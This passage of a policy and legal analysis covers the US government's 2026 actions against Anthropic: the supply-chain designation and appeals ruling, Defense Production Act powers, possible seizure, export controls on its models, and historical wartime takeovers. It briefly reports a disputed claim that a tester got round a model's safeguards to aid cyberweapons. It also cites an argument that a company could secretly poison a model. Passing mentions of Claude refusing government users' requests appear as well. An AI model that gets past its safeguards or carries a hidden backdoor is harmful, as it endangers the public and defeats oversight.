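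At the appeals court hearing on 19 May, two of the three judges doubted that they could second-guess Hegseth. "This is a fundamental black box," said Judge Neomi Rao, and Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Both are Trump appointees. Their concern is reasonable, but it applies equally to the models the Pentagon was buying from Anthropic's competitors. The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, sharply criticised Hegseth's decision.

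On 25 September Katsas and Rao upheld the designation. Katsas wrote that the Department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk under FASCSA (Stanciuc, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The majority did not need the theory of a battlefield shutdown, which the government had abandoned. Anthropic trains Claude, could in theory supply updates, and builds in restrictions that had more than once stopped government users from getting what they asked for.

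The refusals best documented in California happened in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where staff were using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, not the one made for national security work.

Much of the case depended on the meaning of "manipulate". Anthropic argued that because the word ends a list of hostile acts, the law applies only to suppliers that intend harm. The majority held that FASCSA doesn't require malice and noted that the law in the California case was worded differently.

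On free speech, the majority agreed that Anthropic's public statements were protected and that the designation had harmed the company, but saw "no causal connection" between the two. They thought the Department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Department considered essential, not because the company supported more regulation of AI. They also accepted that the Department couldn't wait for a full exchange of arguments, because the war with Iran began within days. Anthropic had prompt notice and could contest the decision afterwards, though its answers didn't change Hegseth's mind. Katsas concluded that the president and the secretary must decide "how best to balance the competing risks".

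Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the law's definition of a supply chain risk. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse summarises her as arguing that the company "did fall within" the definition, but that argument would support the majority, so the summary is probably missing a "not".

The two courts could both be right about their statutes, since one covers only subversion by an adversary and the other covers manipulation by anyone. Their findings on motive are harder to reconcile, but the courts were looking at different acts. Judge Lin had to explain the two posts and the boycott of Anthropic, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed only the FASCSA designation, which the contract dispute explains more easily.

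The majority's reading of "manipulate" puts few limits on a defence secretary. Almost any software company can change its product through updates, so that ability doesn't distinguish dangerous suppliers from safe ones. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asked whether a cloud company would count as a risk if it said it would cut off service over unpaid government bills. Under this ruling, the main protection for such a company is the secretary's good judgement.

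On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, raising all its arguments again. Appeals courts rarely grant such requests. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thought this one had a better chance than most, because there was a dissent, the California court had disagreed and the questions were new. On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance, as Foretek (2026) reported for Law360.

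### What the exclusion cost

Anthropic's direct loss was its place as a military supplier. On 5 March the Department's chief information officer gave its branches 180 days to remove Claude from all their systems. In September the Department said it had stopped using Anthropic's products, including in Palantir's Maven Smart System. The Clearinghouse reports that the Department cancelled Anthropic's contracts after the designation, but the government's lawyers told Judge Lin that the company's federal contracts hadn't yet ended. She attributed this to her injunction.

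Anthropic feared losing business worth far more than the full $200 million. It told the court that the complete set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". The company made this estimate for a lawsuit, but the government didn't rebut it. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. 1789 Capital, an investment firm associated with Donald Trump Jr., dropped a planned investment worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

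Government lawyers cited news reports from April and June that Anthropic's revenue was growing, and argued that the designation had done little damage to its reputation. Judge Lin gave this little weight because her injunction had already suspended the measures she was reviewing. She was right that the growth is not evidence of how much harm the wider boycott would have done, since it lasted only four weeks. But the FASCSA designation stayed in force throughout, so the growth suggests that Anthropic could survive losing the Pentagon as a customer if its other customers were free to stay.

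The designation still affects some contractors. A contractor whose federal contracts include FASCSA's terms may have to identify and report where it uses Claude for government work, and stop if the Department tells it to. Lawyers will have to work out case by case whether these requirements cover the use of Claude in a contractor's own office administration.

The break also hurt the Pentagon, which lost a model that Hegseth had just praised and had to replace it during a war. The military confirmed using "advanced AI tools" against Iran and said that humans made the final decisions. Press reports described Claude as part of its targeting systems. In June Bloomberg asked Amodei about a strike on a school in Minab, which Amnesty International says killed 156 people, 120 of them children. He said that Anthropic didn't know whether the military had used Claude in connection with the strike, but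 that such use would not have crossed either of the company's lines. The two limits that ended the relationship would therefore have let the Pentagon use Claude in most of the war.

### From compulsion to exclusion

Hegseth threatened Anthropic with two punishments on 24 February. He could have used the Defense Production Act to keep Claude available to the military on the state's terms, but he chose the designation, by which the government gave up the product and told others to do the same. Trump wrote, "We don't need it, we don't want it."

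The plan still included some compulsion. Hegseth announced that Anthropic would keep serving the Department for up to six months, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't cooperate. The threat was odd, since Amodei had already offered to help with the transition. The compulsion concerned an orderly exit and was due to end when the Pentagon had a replacement.

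Hegseth probably found it easier to exclude Anthropic because OpenAI and xAI were ready to replace Claude. If Claude had been the only capable model, he might have invoked the Defense Production Act instead, so the outcome shows little about how a government would treat a company it couldn't replace.

Still, the dispute is the best evidence so far of what happens when an American AI company refuses the military's terms. The government punished Anthropic severely, and a court found much of the punishment illegal. But the government did not demand shares, board seats or control of the company in Hegseth's ultimatum or the orders that followed. It would probably not have started by ordering Anthropic's customers to leave if it had wanted to own the company.

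## What powers the US government has to compel or seize an AI company

Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, so no court has decided whether the Act could have forced the company to comply. The argument's third premise, that the state is able to take over, depends partly on such questions. Congress could almost certainly nationalise an AI company by passing a law and paying the owners. A president acting alone has to rely on existing laws, which make it much easier to order a company's products or block its exports than to take over the company.

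### The Defense Production Act, part by part

Congress passed the Act in 1950, soon after the Korean War began. One of its original seven titles let the president requisition private property. Congress let that title and three others expire in 1953 and renewed only Titles I, III and VII, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors federal spending.

Title I of the Defense Production Act gives the government a priority power, which lets it require a company to fill government orders before others. If Anthropic's servers were busy, the Pentagon's requests would run first. The law professor Rozenshtein wrote in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (2026) that the government uses this power regularly, including for software, and that nobody in the Anthropic dispute questioned it.

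Title I also lets the president make a company accept a contract and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks necessary for national defence. During the Korean War the government used allocation to ration aluminium and copper between military and civilian factories. During the coronavirus pandemic it redirected medical supplies and vaccines. Rozenshtein cites James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, who found that presidents have barely used the allocation power since Korea. Courts have therefore said little about its limits.

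According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the president must also find that a material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government can't meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. He could easily make this finding for advanced chips. It would be harder to make for a model, because a company can copy one at almost no cost and Hegseth had told Amodei that the Department had many other suppliers. A single order for the military's own use might not need the finding, since the statute requires it for controlling a material's general distribution among civilians.

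Title III of the Defense Production Act lets the government lend money, guarantee loans, buy goods, promise to buy them later or pay subsidies to expand production. Trump used it in 2026 for natural gas and then for fuel refining, on which he planned to spend $150 million, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*. The Pentagon asked for about $30.4 billion under the Act for fiscal year 2027. Some funding of this kind can be converted into shares, and a House bill to reform the Act would set rules for equity investments. An AI company can decline the money, though, so Title III gives the state influence only over companies that want the funding.

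Title VII of the Defense Production Act lets the government demand information from companies. In a 2023 order, President Biden used this power to make AI companies report on their training runs, safety tests and protection of model weights. Republicans called this overreach, and Trump cancelled the order. Biden's use of the Act was far milder than Hegseth's threat, but the precedent makes it harder for a company to argue that the Act doesn't cover AI at all.

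Anyone who wilfully disobeys an order under Title I risks a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is tiny for a company with billions of dollars in revenue, but the prison term might worry its executives. The government can also ask a judge to order the company to comply.

Most of these powers expire unless Congress renews them, and they lapsed in October and November 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) explains that a defence law of December 2025 renewed them until 30 September 2026, and that a few provisions are exempt from expiry. A stopgap spending law that Trump signed on 2 September moved the date to 11 December 2026, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). If Congress does not extend the powers again by then, the president loses the power to issue Title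 I orders until it does.

The House reform bill would renew the Act until 2031 but would let the president use Title I only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. A committee approved it 41–0 in April 2026, though by mid-August nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate. The new condition might not restrain a president much, because presidents declare national emergencies themselves.

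### Claude without limits, or a new Claude

Hegseth's demand for Claude without restrictions could mean removing the usage limits from the contract without changing the model, or making Anthropic train a Claude that no longer refuses certain requests. Rozenshtein thinks the legal answer depends on which one the government demanded.

If the government wanted only the contract changed, it would argue that Claude is the same product with or without the limits. Anthropic would answer that its usage policy is part of the service and that it doesn't sell unrestricted Claude to anyone. The Act's regulations help Anthropic a little, because they normally let a company reject an order from a buyer who won't meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment". However, the Commerce Department can override this. The government could also use the allocation power, which lets the president allocate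 services "upon such conditions" as he chooses.

Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who has studied how the Act applies to AI, told Rozenshtein that neither side's argument was "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thinks the broad wording on allocation slightly favours the government. There is also some precedent for forcing a supplier to sell on terms it dislikes. In January 2001 President Clinton used the Act to make gas companies keep supplying PG&E, a Californian utility that had stopped paying its bills. But those companies were worried about getting paid and did not object to what PG&E did with the gas.

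The government would have a weaker case for compelling the company to retrain Claude, because a retrained Claude looks much more like a new product. Federal agencies have claimed that the Act lets them order things a company doesn't normally make. Baker replied that if Congress had meant this, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law". By default, the regulations also let a company turn down an order for an item it doesn't supply. Under the "major questions" doctrine, judges expect a clear statement from Congress before they let officials claim vast powers. The Supreme Court had recently used that doctrine to strike down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs.

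The government could argue that retraining Claude is a service under the Defense Production Act, because the Act's definition of "services" includes developing a critical technology item. The nearest comparison is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A judge in New York refused to order it because Congress had not granted such authority. The government would start from a stronger position than the FBI did, because the Defense Production Act does authorise compulsion, whereas the FBI was relying on the All Writs Act, a general law about court orders.

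Anthropic could also claim that choosing how Claude behaves is a form of speech, and that the First Amendment stops the government from making the company train a model to express values the company rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court accepted that some algorithmic curation of content is protected expression, but several justices doubted how far that protection extends. Nobody knows whether it covers training a language model.

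Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026), lawyers at Jones Walker, read Hegseth's threat as an attempt to make a company redesign its product's safety features. They said it was probably the most expansive act of government AI regulation in American history. That description fits a demand for retraining, but Rozenshtein thought Hegseth was more likely demanding a contract change, and Hegseth's reported words fit either demand.

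The government has a better chance of winning in court on the demand about the contract, but Claude would still refuse whatever Anthropic had trained it to refuse. A retraining order would give the Pentagon more of what it wanted but would be harder to defend. The two demands aren't entirely distinct, because Anthropic already trains Claude Gov for national security customers. Government lawyers could argue that they are only ordering more of a service Anthropic already performs.

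If Hegseth had issued an order, Bullock expected Anthropic to comply under protest and ask a judge for a temporary block, which can take only days to get. But a government can benefit from the Act without winning such a case. Rozenshtein quotes Baker as saying that "potential authority" is sometimes enough to get a result through consultation, though Anthropic's refusal shows that it isn't always.

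### Why a president can't simply take the company

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills and keep them running because steelworkers were about to strike. He said a stoppage would endanger the troops. The companies sued, and on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*.

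Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that the president needs authority from the Constitution or from an act of Congress, and that Truman had neither. Being commander in chief did not entitle him to take private property to settle a labour dispute at home. The Defense Production Act still contained its requisition power then, but the government hadn't followed the required procedure, which it called too cumbersome for the crisis.

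Judges now rely more on the separate opinion of Justice Robert Jackson, who sorted presidential actions into three categories:

- When Congress has authorised the action, the president's power is at its greatest.
- When Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, he acts in a "zone of twilight", and the result may depend on events more than on legal theory.
- When he acts against the will of Congress, his power is at its "lowest ebb", and he can win only if the Constitution gives him a power that Congress can't limit.

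Jackson put the steel seizure in the last category because Congress had passed laws on when and how the government could take property, and Truman had ignored them. In 1947 Congress had also considered letting presidents seize plants in labour disputes and decided against it.

If a president sent troops and officials into Anthropic's offices with no new law, Anthropic would argue that the seizure went against the will of Congress, which dropped the requisition power from the Defense Production Act in 1953. The government would probably reply that Congress has never considered the seizure of AI companies, which would put the case in the "zone of twilight", where the president's authority is uncertain. Anthropic's argument seems better, since Congress has renewed the rest of the Act dozens of times without restoring that power. The war with Iran wouldn't settle the matter, because the country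 was also at war when the Supreme Court ruled against Truman's seizure of the steel mills. The D.C. Circuit deferred to Hegseth in September 2026, but it was applying a law that Congress had passed about what the military may refuse to buy.

The government could try one older statute, the Selective Service Act of 1948, which is better known for the military draft. It still lets the president order goods for the armed forces from a company that can make them and, if the company refuses, take over its "plant, mine, or other facility" and run it. To use this on Anthropic, he would have to persuade a court that a model counts among the "articles or materials" in the law, and that Congress had authorised the military to buy it. The wording fits a shell factory much better than an AI company. Still, the claim that presidents have no seizure power at all is too strong.

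### What a takeover would cost

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking private property for public use "without just compensation". Courts usually set this at market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. The government must also pay for temporary seizures. In 1949 the Supreme Court held that the owner of an Omaha laundry, which the army had taken over during the Second World War, was entitled to payment for lost customers as well as rent for the building. The ruling matters for AI companies because most of their value lies in their models, staff and customers.

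A company's market value is its share price multiplied by its number of shares. Published figures for Anthropic conflict, and such figures can differ even at the same share price, depending on which shares are counted. A hypothetical company with 2 billion shares at $500 each would be worth $1 trillion, or $1.1 trillion if another 200 million shares promised to staff were counted. We use $1 trillion as an example because it is a convenient size, and the results can be scaled up or down.

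| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Senate committee's proposed defence spending for fiscal 2027 | $1,073 billion |
| All of a $1 trillion AI company | $1,000 billion |
| Half of it | $500 billion |
| 9.9% of it | $99 billion |
| Requested for government-owned AI infrastructure | $46 billion |
| Price of the government's 9.9% of Intel | $8.9 billion |

The defence figure comes from the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. Buying the whole company would use up 93 percent of that amount. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that the administration wanted more, about $1.45 trillion in total, including $350 billion through a separate budget bill. Congress still hadn't agreed on a total in early December, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be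 Cut’*.

The price the government paid for its Intel stake valued the whole company at about $90 billion. The same percentage of a $1 trillion company would cost 11 times as much and, on Intel's terms, would not give the government control. Intel was also waiting for federal grants that could pay for a stake, and no AI company is known to be in that position.

Cost is a weaker obstacle than it looks, however. Courts usually let an authorised taking go ahead and settle the price afterwards, so the government wouldn't need the money immediately. It could borrow, and it would own a valuable asset that it might later sell. Congress has provided very large sums in emergencies before. But the owners could dispute the price for years, because the company's value depends on inventions it hasn't made yet.

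A government could also lower the price of a takeover by first limiting a company's exports or refusing to buy from it. Either measure can reduce the company's value, and the government normally owes nothing for it. In principle, courts ignore a fall in value caused by the taking itself, but the owners would have to prove that the earlier measures were part of the same plan.

### Stopping exports instead

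The government has already shown that it can use export controls to overpower an AI company quickly. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about the company's two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic now needed a licence before providing them to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours. Woodward and Rogoyski's *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) points out that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or any contractual remedy.

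The government didn't publish its legal basis. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought it was most likely the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the regulations under it. These cover technology as well as goods, and they treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. Officials can impose a licence requirement on a company immediately, without public consultation, by sending it an "is informed" letter. They had used such letters before to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model.

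Rozenshtein found the legal basis plausible for a model's weights, which are clearly technology. But ordinary Claude users never receive the weights. They send text to Anthropic's servers and get text back. Export law has not traditionally covered foreigners who use American software remotely, though the House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 that would extend it to them. Dangerous answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might count as controlled technology. But to ban all foreign access on that ground, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't stop those answers.

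The two sides disagreed about this. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a way round Fable's safeguards that could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had found a few minor vulnerabilities that the government already knew about and other public models could also find. The White House called the controls "a last resort". Anthropic said it had received a 90-minute ultimatum with no technical details, according to CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy. Outsiders can't tell who was right without the test results.

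The government's actions seem inconsistent. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) pointed out that the executive order on voluntary reviews, which Trump had signed ten days earlier, explicitly ruled out compulsory licensing. Officials reportedly had no plans to control other companies' models with similar abilities. Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out "forever". His remark doesn't prove that the Commerce Department acted to punish Anthropic, but it weakens the claim that the department was only responding to a security flaw.

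Negotiation ended the suspension. By 30 June the Commerce Department had authorised release to certain trusted partners, and it later lifted the restrictions. But other companies had seen how fast the department could act. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) described the new review system as "voluntary" but backed by the threat of immediate export controls. Industry representatives told Politico they were wary of pressing the White House for clearer rules in case it used such controls on them, according to PYMNTS. One adviser said the companies seemed to be "walking on eggshells".

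In October 2026 Emil Michael warned that AI companies that do not cooperate could face export controls. This was a threat, even though the Commerce Department, not the Pentagon, issues the licences. It weakens the government's position in any later lawsuit, because a company could quote it as evidence that a control was meant as punishment. The company would still find it hard to win, because Congress has exempted export control decisions from most of the ordinary court review of government agencies. It would probably have to show that the order violated the Constitution.

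Export control is quick and cheap, and the government doesn't have to run the company afterwards. But it can only get a company to give the Pentagon an unrestricted version of its model by making refusal too expensive. Each use also gives foreign customers a reason to look for other suppliers. Lawfare noted that the most available alternatives are Chinese, and that Singapore's national model already builds on Qwen, a Chinese family of models.

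### Keeping a seized company running

Truman's plan depended on steelworkers turning up for work, and a government that seized an AI company would depend on its researchers even more. Title I lets the president direct contracts, materials and services, but it doesn't let him conscript engineers. Most of these companies are also based in California, where employers generally can't legally stop staff from joining a competitor.

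OpenAI's staff showed in November 2023 how quickly they might leave. When the board dismissed Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and he was back within days. The comparison with a government takeover is imperfect, because Microsoft had offered them jobs and many had shares whose value depended on the outcome. Researchers could go to another company if the government took over only theirs, but if it took over all the leading ones, they would have to choose between working for the state, joining a smaller firm and moving abroad.

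Many of them are foreign, which makes the problem worse. Foreign-born people make up as much as 70 percent of technical staff at the leading companies, according to the Lawfare article. A secret government project would need staff with security clearances, which most foreigners can't get. In June the export order barred Anthropic's foreign employees from its best models, including some it might have needed to fix the fault officials were complaining about. Some foreign staff might still stay after a takeover, because their visas depend on their jobs.

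The government could limit staff departures by keeping the same managers, salaries and offices, much as it uses private contractors to run its nuclear weapons laboratories. Most employees might then stay, particularly those who think the work is important for national defence. But the state would still depend on the managers whose refusal had led to the seizure.

The seized company would also need computing power, and Anthropic gets much of its from Amazon, so seizing Anthropic wouldn't give the government the machines that run Claude. Officials could use Title I to make suppliers fill the company's orders first or, more controversially, to claim scarce chips. They could also build their own data centres, but the $46 billion they requested for this was part of the separate $350 billion budget bill, which by early December appeared to have reached a dead end in Congress.

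The government would also have to keep spending after it bought the company. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of the most advanced models multiplies by 2 to 3.5 each year. At that rate, a new model would cost 8 to 43 times as much after three years. Private investors pay most of this now. After a takeover, the state would have to pay it, or the company would fall behind the remaining private ones.

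People who expect AI to automate AI research think the threat of mass resignation, which protects a company today, will protect it less each year. If models can design experiments, write the code and train their successors, a government with the weights and enough computing power could keep improving the model with far fewer researchers, even if the people who built it resigned.

The reply is plausible about the direction, but much depends on how complete the automation is. A system that does 90 percent of the work still needs the people who do the rest, and they would be the hardest to replace. The government would also have to trust a model trained by the company it had just seized, after government lawyers had argued that Anthropic might secretly poison a model. Automation would probably also increase the need for computing power, since the government would have to run the automated researchers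 as well as the model that soldiers use.

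## Takeovers and refusals in other times and countries

The US government has seized and run companies, mostly during the two world wars. It took over railways, coal mines, gun makers and a mail-order retailer, and gave nearly all of them back. If refusing the military's terms leads to takeover, American examples are most likely to be among these seizures.

### American seizures in two world wars

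Justice Felix Frankfurter listed the earlier seizures in an appendix to his opinion when the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Truman's takeover of the steel mills in 1952. The table gives the best-known cases and a few obscure ones in which a company defied the government.

| Company or industry | Period of control | Length | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railways | December 1917 to March 1920 | 26 months | Congestion, poor operation and labour trouble |
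| Telegraph and telephone networks | July 1918 to July 1919 | 12 months | Labour trouble |
| Smith & Wesson (guns) | September 1918 to January 1919 | 4½ months | Rejected a ruling on union rights |
| Federal Enameling & Stamping | September to December 1918 | Under 3 months | Failed to fill a compulsory order |
| Mosler Safe | September 1918 to February 1919 | 5 months | Failed to fill a compulsory order |
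| S. A. Woods (shells and machinery) | August 1942 to August 1945 | 3 years | Rejected a ruling on union terms |
| Montgomery Ward (retail), Chicago | April to May 1944 | 2 weeks | Rejected a ruling on its union contract |
| Montgomery Ward, nine cities | December 1944 to October 1945 | Nearly 10 months | A strike in the same long dispute |
| Lord Manufacturing (aircraft parts) | October 1944 to August 1945 | 10 months | Refused to sell at the government's prices |

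Smith & Wesson, an arms supplier, defied Washington in wartime over its workers' right to join unions. Unlike Anthropic, it never objected to what the military did with its product, and it was eager to make more guns. In August 1918 the War Labor Board, which settled disputes in war industries, ruled that the company's workers could join unions. The company also had to reinstate, with back pay, anyone it had dismissed in breach of the board's principles, according to the newspaper report *Workers Allowed to Form Unions*. *Smith & Wesson Enter a Protest* reports that the company told the secretary of war that the board's "fantastic method" would reduce output. President Wilson approved a government takeover of the company within weeks. *Disloyal Strikers*, published in the New Zealand Herald in 1918, presented the takeover as proof that he would be as hard on employers as on workers, since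 he had just denounced a group of strikers for defying the same board.

Montgomery Ward's dispute was also about a union. *Remembering the Montgomery Ward Seizure* (Waxman and Weitzman, 2020) describes how the company's chairman, Sewell Avery, refused to renew a union contract or obey the War Labor Board. After a strike, Roosevelt ordered the seizure of the Chicago headquarters, and two soldiers carried Avery out of the building. In a Gallup poll, about 60 percent of Americans said the seizure was a mistake. The government left after two weeks, during which Avery kept managing most of the business by telephone.

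Montgomery Ward's lawyers said the company, which sold clothes and farm supplies, had little to do with the war. But to obtain scarce materials, it had repeatedly described itself as essential to the war effort, and Attorney General Francis Biddle used those statements against it. An AI company that calls itself vital to national security when it wants chips or electricity gives a future attorney general the same argument.

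Frankfurter's list of seizures has 58 entries between June 1941 and Japan's surrender in August 1945, 50 of which he classed as connected with labour disputes. The figures are rough, because a single entry can cover one factory or the country's coal mines, but other accounts agree. Waxman and Weitzman count more than four dozen seizures in labour disputes, and ABA Journal's *April 8, 1952* says that most seizures of the period involved such disputes. National WWII Museum's *The Smith–Connally Act and Labor Battles on the Home Front* says that Congress wrote the 1943 wartime seizure law in response to some 1,200 strikes.

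The other eight cases mostly involved bad management. The Navy took over a bearings factory that its owners ran inefficiently, and the government replaced the directors of an explosives company after $1.4 million in overpayments, presumably bribes, to purchasing officers.

"Labour dispute" can be a misleading label, however. Frankfurter recorded no stoppage in about ten of the 50 cases, and in some of those the government wanted to punish defiance. S. A. Woods was producing shells at full capacity when the Army took it over. In 1943 the Army seized leather tanneries in Massachusetts that were making material for pocketbooks. Fairchild and Grossman's *The Army and Industrial Manpower* (1959) quotes an Army labour specialist who explained privately that "the government doesn't care about the production of these plants as such". The government wanted to enforce the board's rulings and its own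 ban on wartime strikes.

The best historical support for Karp's warning is that a government at war seized companies to make an example of them, sometimes when it had no need of their goods. But dropping a contract would have been a poor way to enforce a labour ruling, because the workers would have lost their jobs. Hegseth, by contrast, wanted a model without the supplier's limits, and other companies were offering one.

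Only three of the 69 entries from the two world wars look like refusals of military orders or terms, and two of those may have been failures to deliver. The clearest refusal was by Lord Manufacturing, which made rubber and metal mountings that protect equipment from vibration. Roosevelt stated in his seizure order that the company had "wilfully refused" to supply war materials at the fixed prices. Navy officials ran the company until the war ended. Judge Gibson (1945), in *Lord Mfg. Co. v. Collisson*, heard the company's request to stop them from transferring or seizing certain property. Four years later Chief Judge Jones (1949), in *Lord Mfg. Co. v. United States*, was still dealing with what the government owed for the mountings.

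Lord objected to the price. Among the cases for which Frankfurter gave a cause, no company lost its factory for trying to limit how the armed forces used its product. An "any lawful use" dispute is therefore new, and we can't tell from the wartime record what a government would do if it had no other supplier.

Past seizures have depended heavily on the managers. At Air Associates, an aircraft parts maker, the War Department pressed the board to replace the executives and got a union contract. Fairchild and Grossman report that production fell behind again within three months of the government returning the company, and improved only when the old management regained control. At S. A. Woods the owners would not cooperate, so the government hired a Texan maker of cotton machinery to run the factory. The government could in theory hire one AI company to run another, but keeping the researchers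 would be harder than keeping machinists was for the Army in 1942.

### A monopoly by design: the Atomic Energy Act of 1946

Nuclear technology is the usual example of a government taking control of something too powerful for private hands. The Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed in August 1946, created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and gave it ownership of nearly all the material that could fuel a bomb, along with the plants that produced it. The law barred private companies from owning either. It also made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, whoever had discovered it.

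The US government had paid to develop nuclear technology through the Manhattan Project, so when it established a state monopoly in 1946, there was no private nuclear industry to nationalise. Frontier AI began with private companies spending their investors' money. A government that wanted a similar monopoly now would have to buy or seize existing businesses.

Contractors still did most of the work. The commission took over roughly 4,000 civilian government workers and 38,000 contractor employees. The University of California ran the Los Alamos laboratory. DuPont, which had built and operated the plutonium works at Hanford, wanted to leave after the war, and General Electric replaced it in 1946. So a company could withdraw even from the one field the state had reserved for itself, if another was ready to take over. Congress loosened the monopoly in 1954 by allowing private companies to own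 reactors under licence, and ten years later it ended the ban on private ownership of nuclear fuel.

Grogan generalises from cases like this, writing that AI is coming under government authority like every technology with civilian and military uses that has changed the balance of state power. "Every" is too strong if authority means ownership or command. In the 1990s the US government treated strong encryption as a munition for export purposes and promoted the Clipper chip, which would have let officials decode calls. Few customers wanted the chip, and by 2000 the government had relaxed most of the export limits. Grogan is right if authority just means regulation, export controls and large military orders, but in that sense computers and airliners are under state authority too.

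### Yahoo, Apple and the refusals that led to no seizure

In 2007 the US government ordered Yahoo to hand over the communications of foreign targets without individual warrants, under a new surveillance law. Yahoo refused, arguing that this violated the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret, ruled against the company in April 2008. While Yahoo was still resisting, the government asked the court to fine it at least $250,000 a day, doubling every week. Two of Yahoo's lawyers, Marc Zwillinger and Jacob Sommer, later calculated that this would have cost the company more than $25 million in the first month and more than $400 million in the second. Yahoo began to comply in May and lost its appeal in August.

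The government could impose fines like that, so it had no reason to take over the company. But the fines depended on a law that required Yahoo to hand over the data. No law required Anthropic to accept a contract term, which is one reason Hegseth had to look for other threats.

After a couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015, the FBI couldn't unlock an iPhone that one of them had used. In February 2016 a federal magistrate ordered Apple to write software that would remove the phone's protection against repeated guesses at the passcode. Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, refused in an open letter, saying the same software could be used to unlock other people's phones.

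The government came closest to seizing anything in a footnote to a court filing, where prosecutors suggested that if Apple preferred not to do the work, it could hand over its source code and the electronic signature that makes an iPhone accept new software. For an AI company, the equivalent would be the model's weights and training code. The government never pursued the demand. The day before the hearing, it said that an outside party had offered a way into the phone, and a week later it dropped the case. Donald Trump, who had called for a boycott of Apple as a presidential candidate, could order federal agencies to boycott Anthropic ten years later.

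In 2013 the email service Lavabit resisted handing over the encryption keys that protected all its users, and a court fined it $10,000. Its founder, Ladar Levison, then took a third course and closed the business. Closing would be far harder for a frontier AI company, because it has thousands of staff and its investors would probably sue.

These companies resisted the police or intelligence agencies rather than a military customer, and none was the only source of a decisive weapon. Someone who expects AI to become such a weapon can reasonably reject the comparison on that ground. Still, all three cases involved national security or terrorism, and in each the government used ordinary legal pressure or found a way round the company.

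### What the lists leave out

A list of seizures leaves out every company that refused and kept its business, so it is weak evidence of how risky refusing is. If three companies lost their factories after refusing military orders, the list would be the same whether five companies had refused or 300, but the risk would be 60 percent in the first case and 1 percent in the second.

Refusals are hard to count because both sides often keep them quiet. The public didn't learn until 2013 that Yahoo was the company in the secret case. When a supplier politely declines, an official may go to another one, as the Pentagon did after Google left Project Maven. Few people would have heard of Google's withdrawal if its staff hadn't protested.

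At least six of the 18 seizure laws that Frankfurter summarised allowed the government to take a plant whose owner refused to fill its orders or give them priority. Companies knew this, and many may have accepted terms they disliked because the threat was credible. Those cases don't appear among the seizures. The small number of wartime seizures over military orders could therefore mean that the government rarely cared enough to act, or that it rarely needed to.

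For the same reason, the cases of Yahoo and Apple don't prove that refusing is safe. They are famous partly because the companies were rich enough to fight. To estimate the risk, a historian would need a list of all the companies that received a demand, whether or not they complied. No such list seems to exist for military suppliers.

### What research on expropriation finds

Economists have more systematically studied the related question of when governments seize foreign investors' property. Raymond Vernon's *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971) called the basic pattern the "obsolescing bargain". A government that wants a mine but lacks capital and expertise offers a foreign company generous terms. Once the company has dug the mine, it can't move it, and local engineers are learning to run it. The government then needs the company less, so it raises taxes, demands a share or takes the mine.

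In *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector* (2011), Sergei Guriev, Anton Kolotilin and Konstantin Sonin studied nationalisations of oil companies around the world from 1960 to 2006. They found that governments were more likely to nationalise when oil prices were high and when political institutions did little to restrain rulers. They argue that this happens because the government can't credibly promise never to seize a company, and the company can't credibly promise to keep paying high taxes when profits are large.

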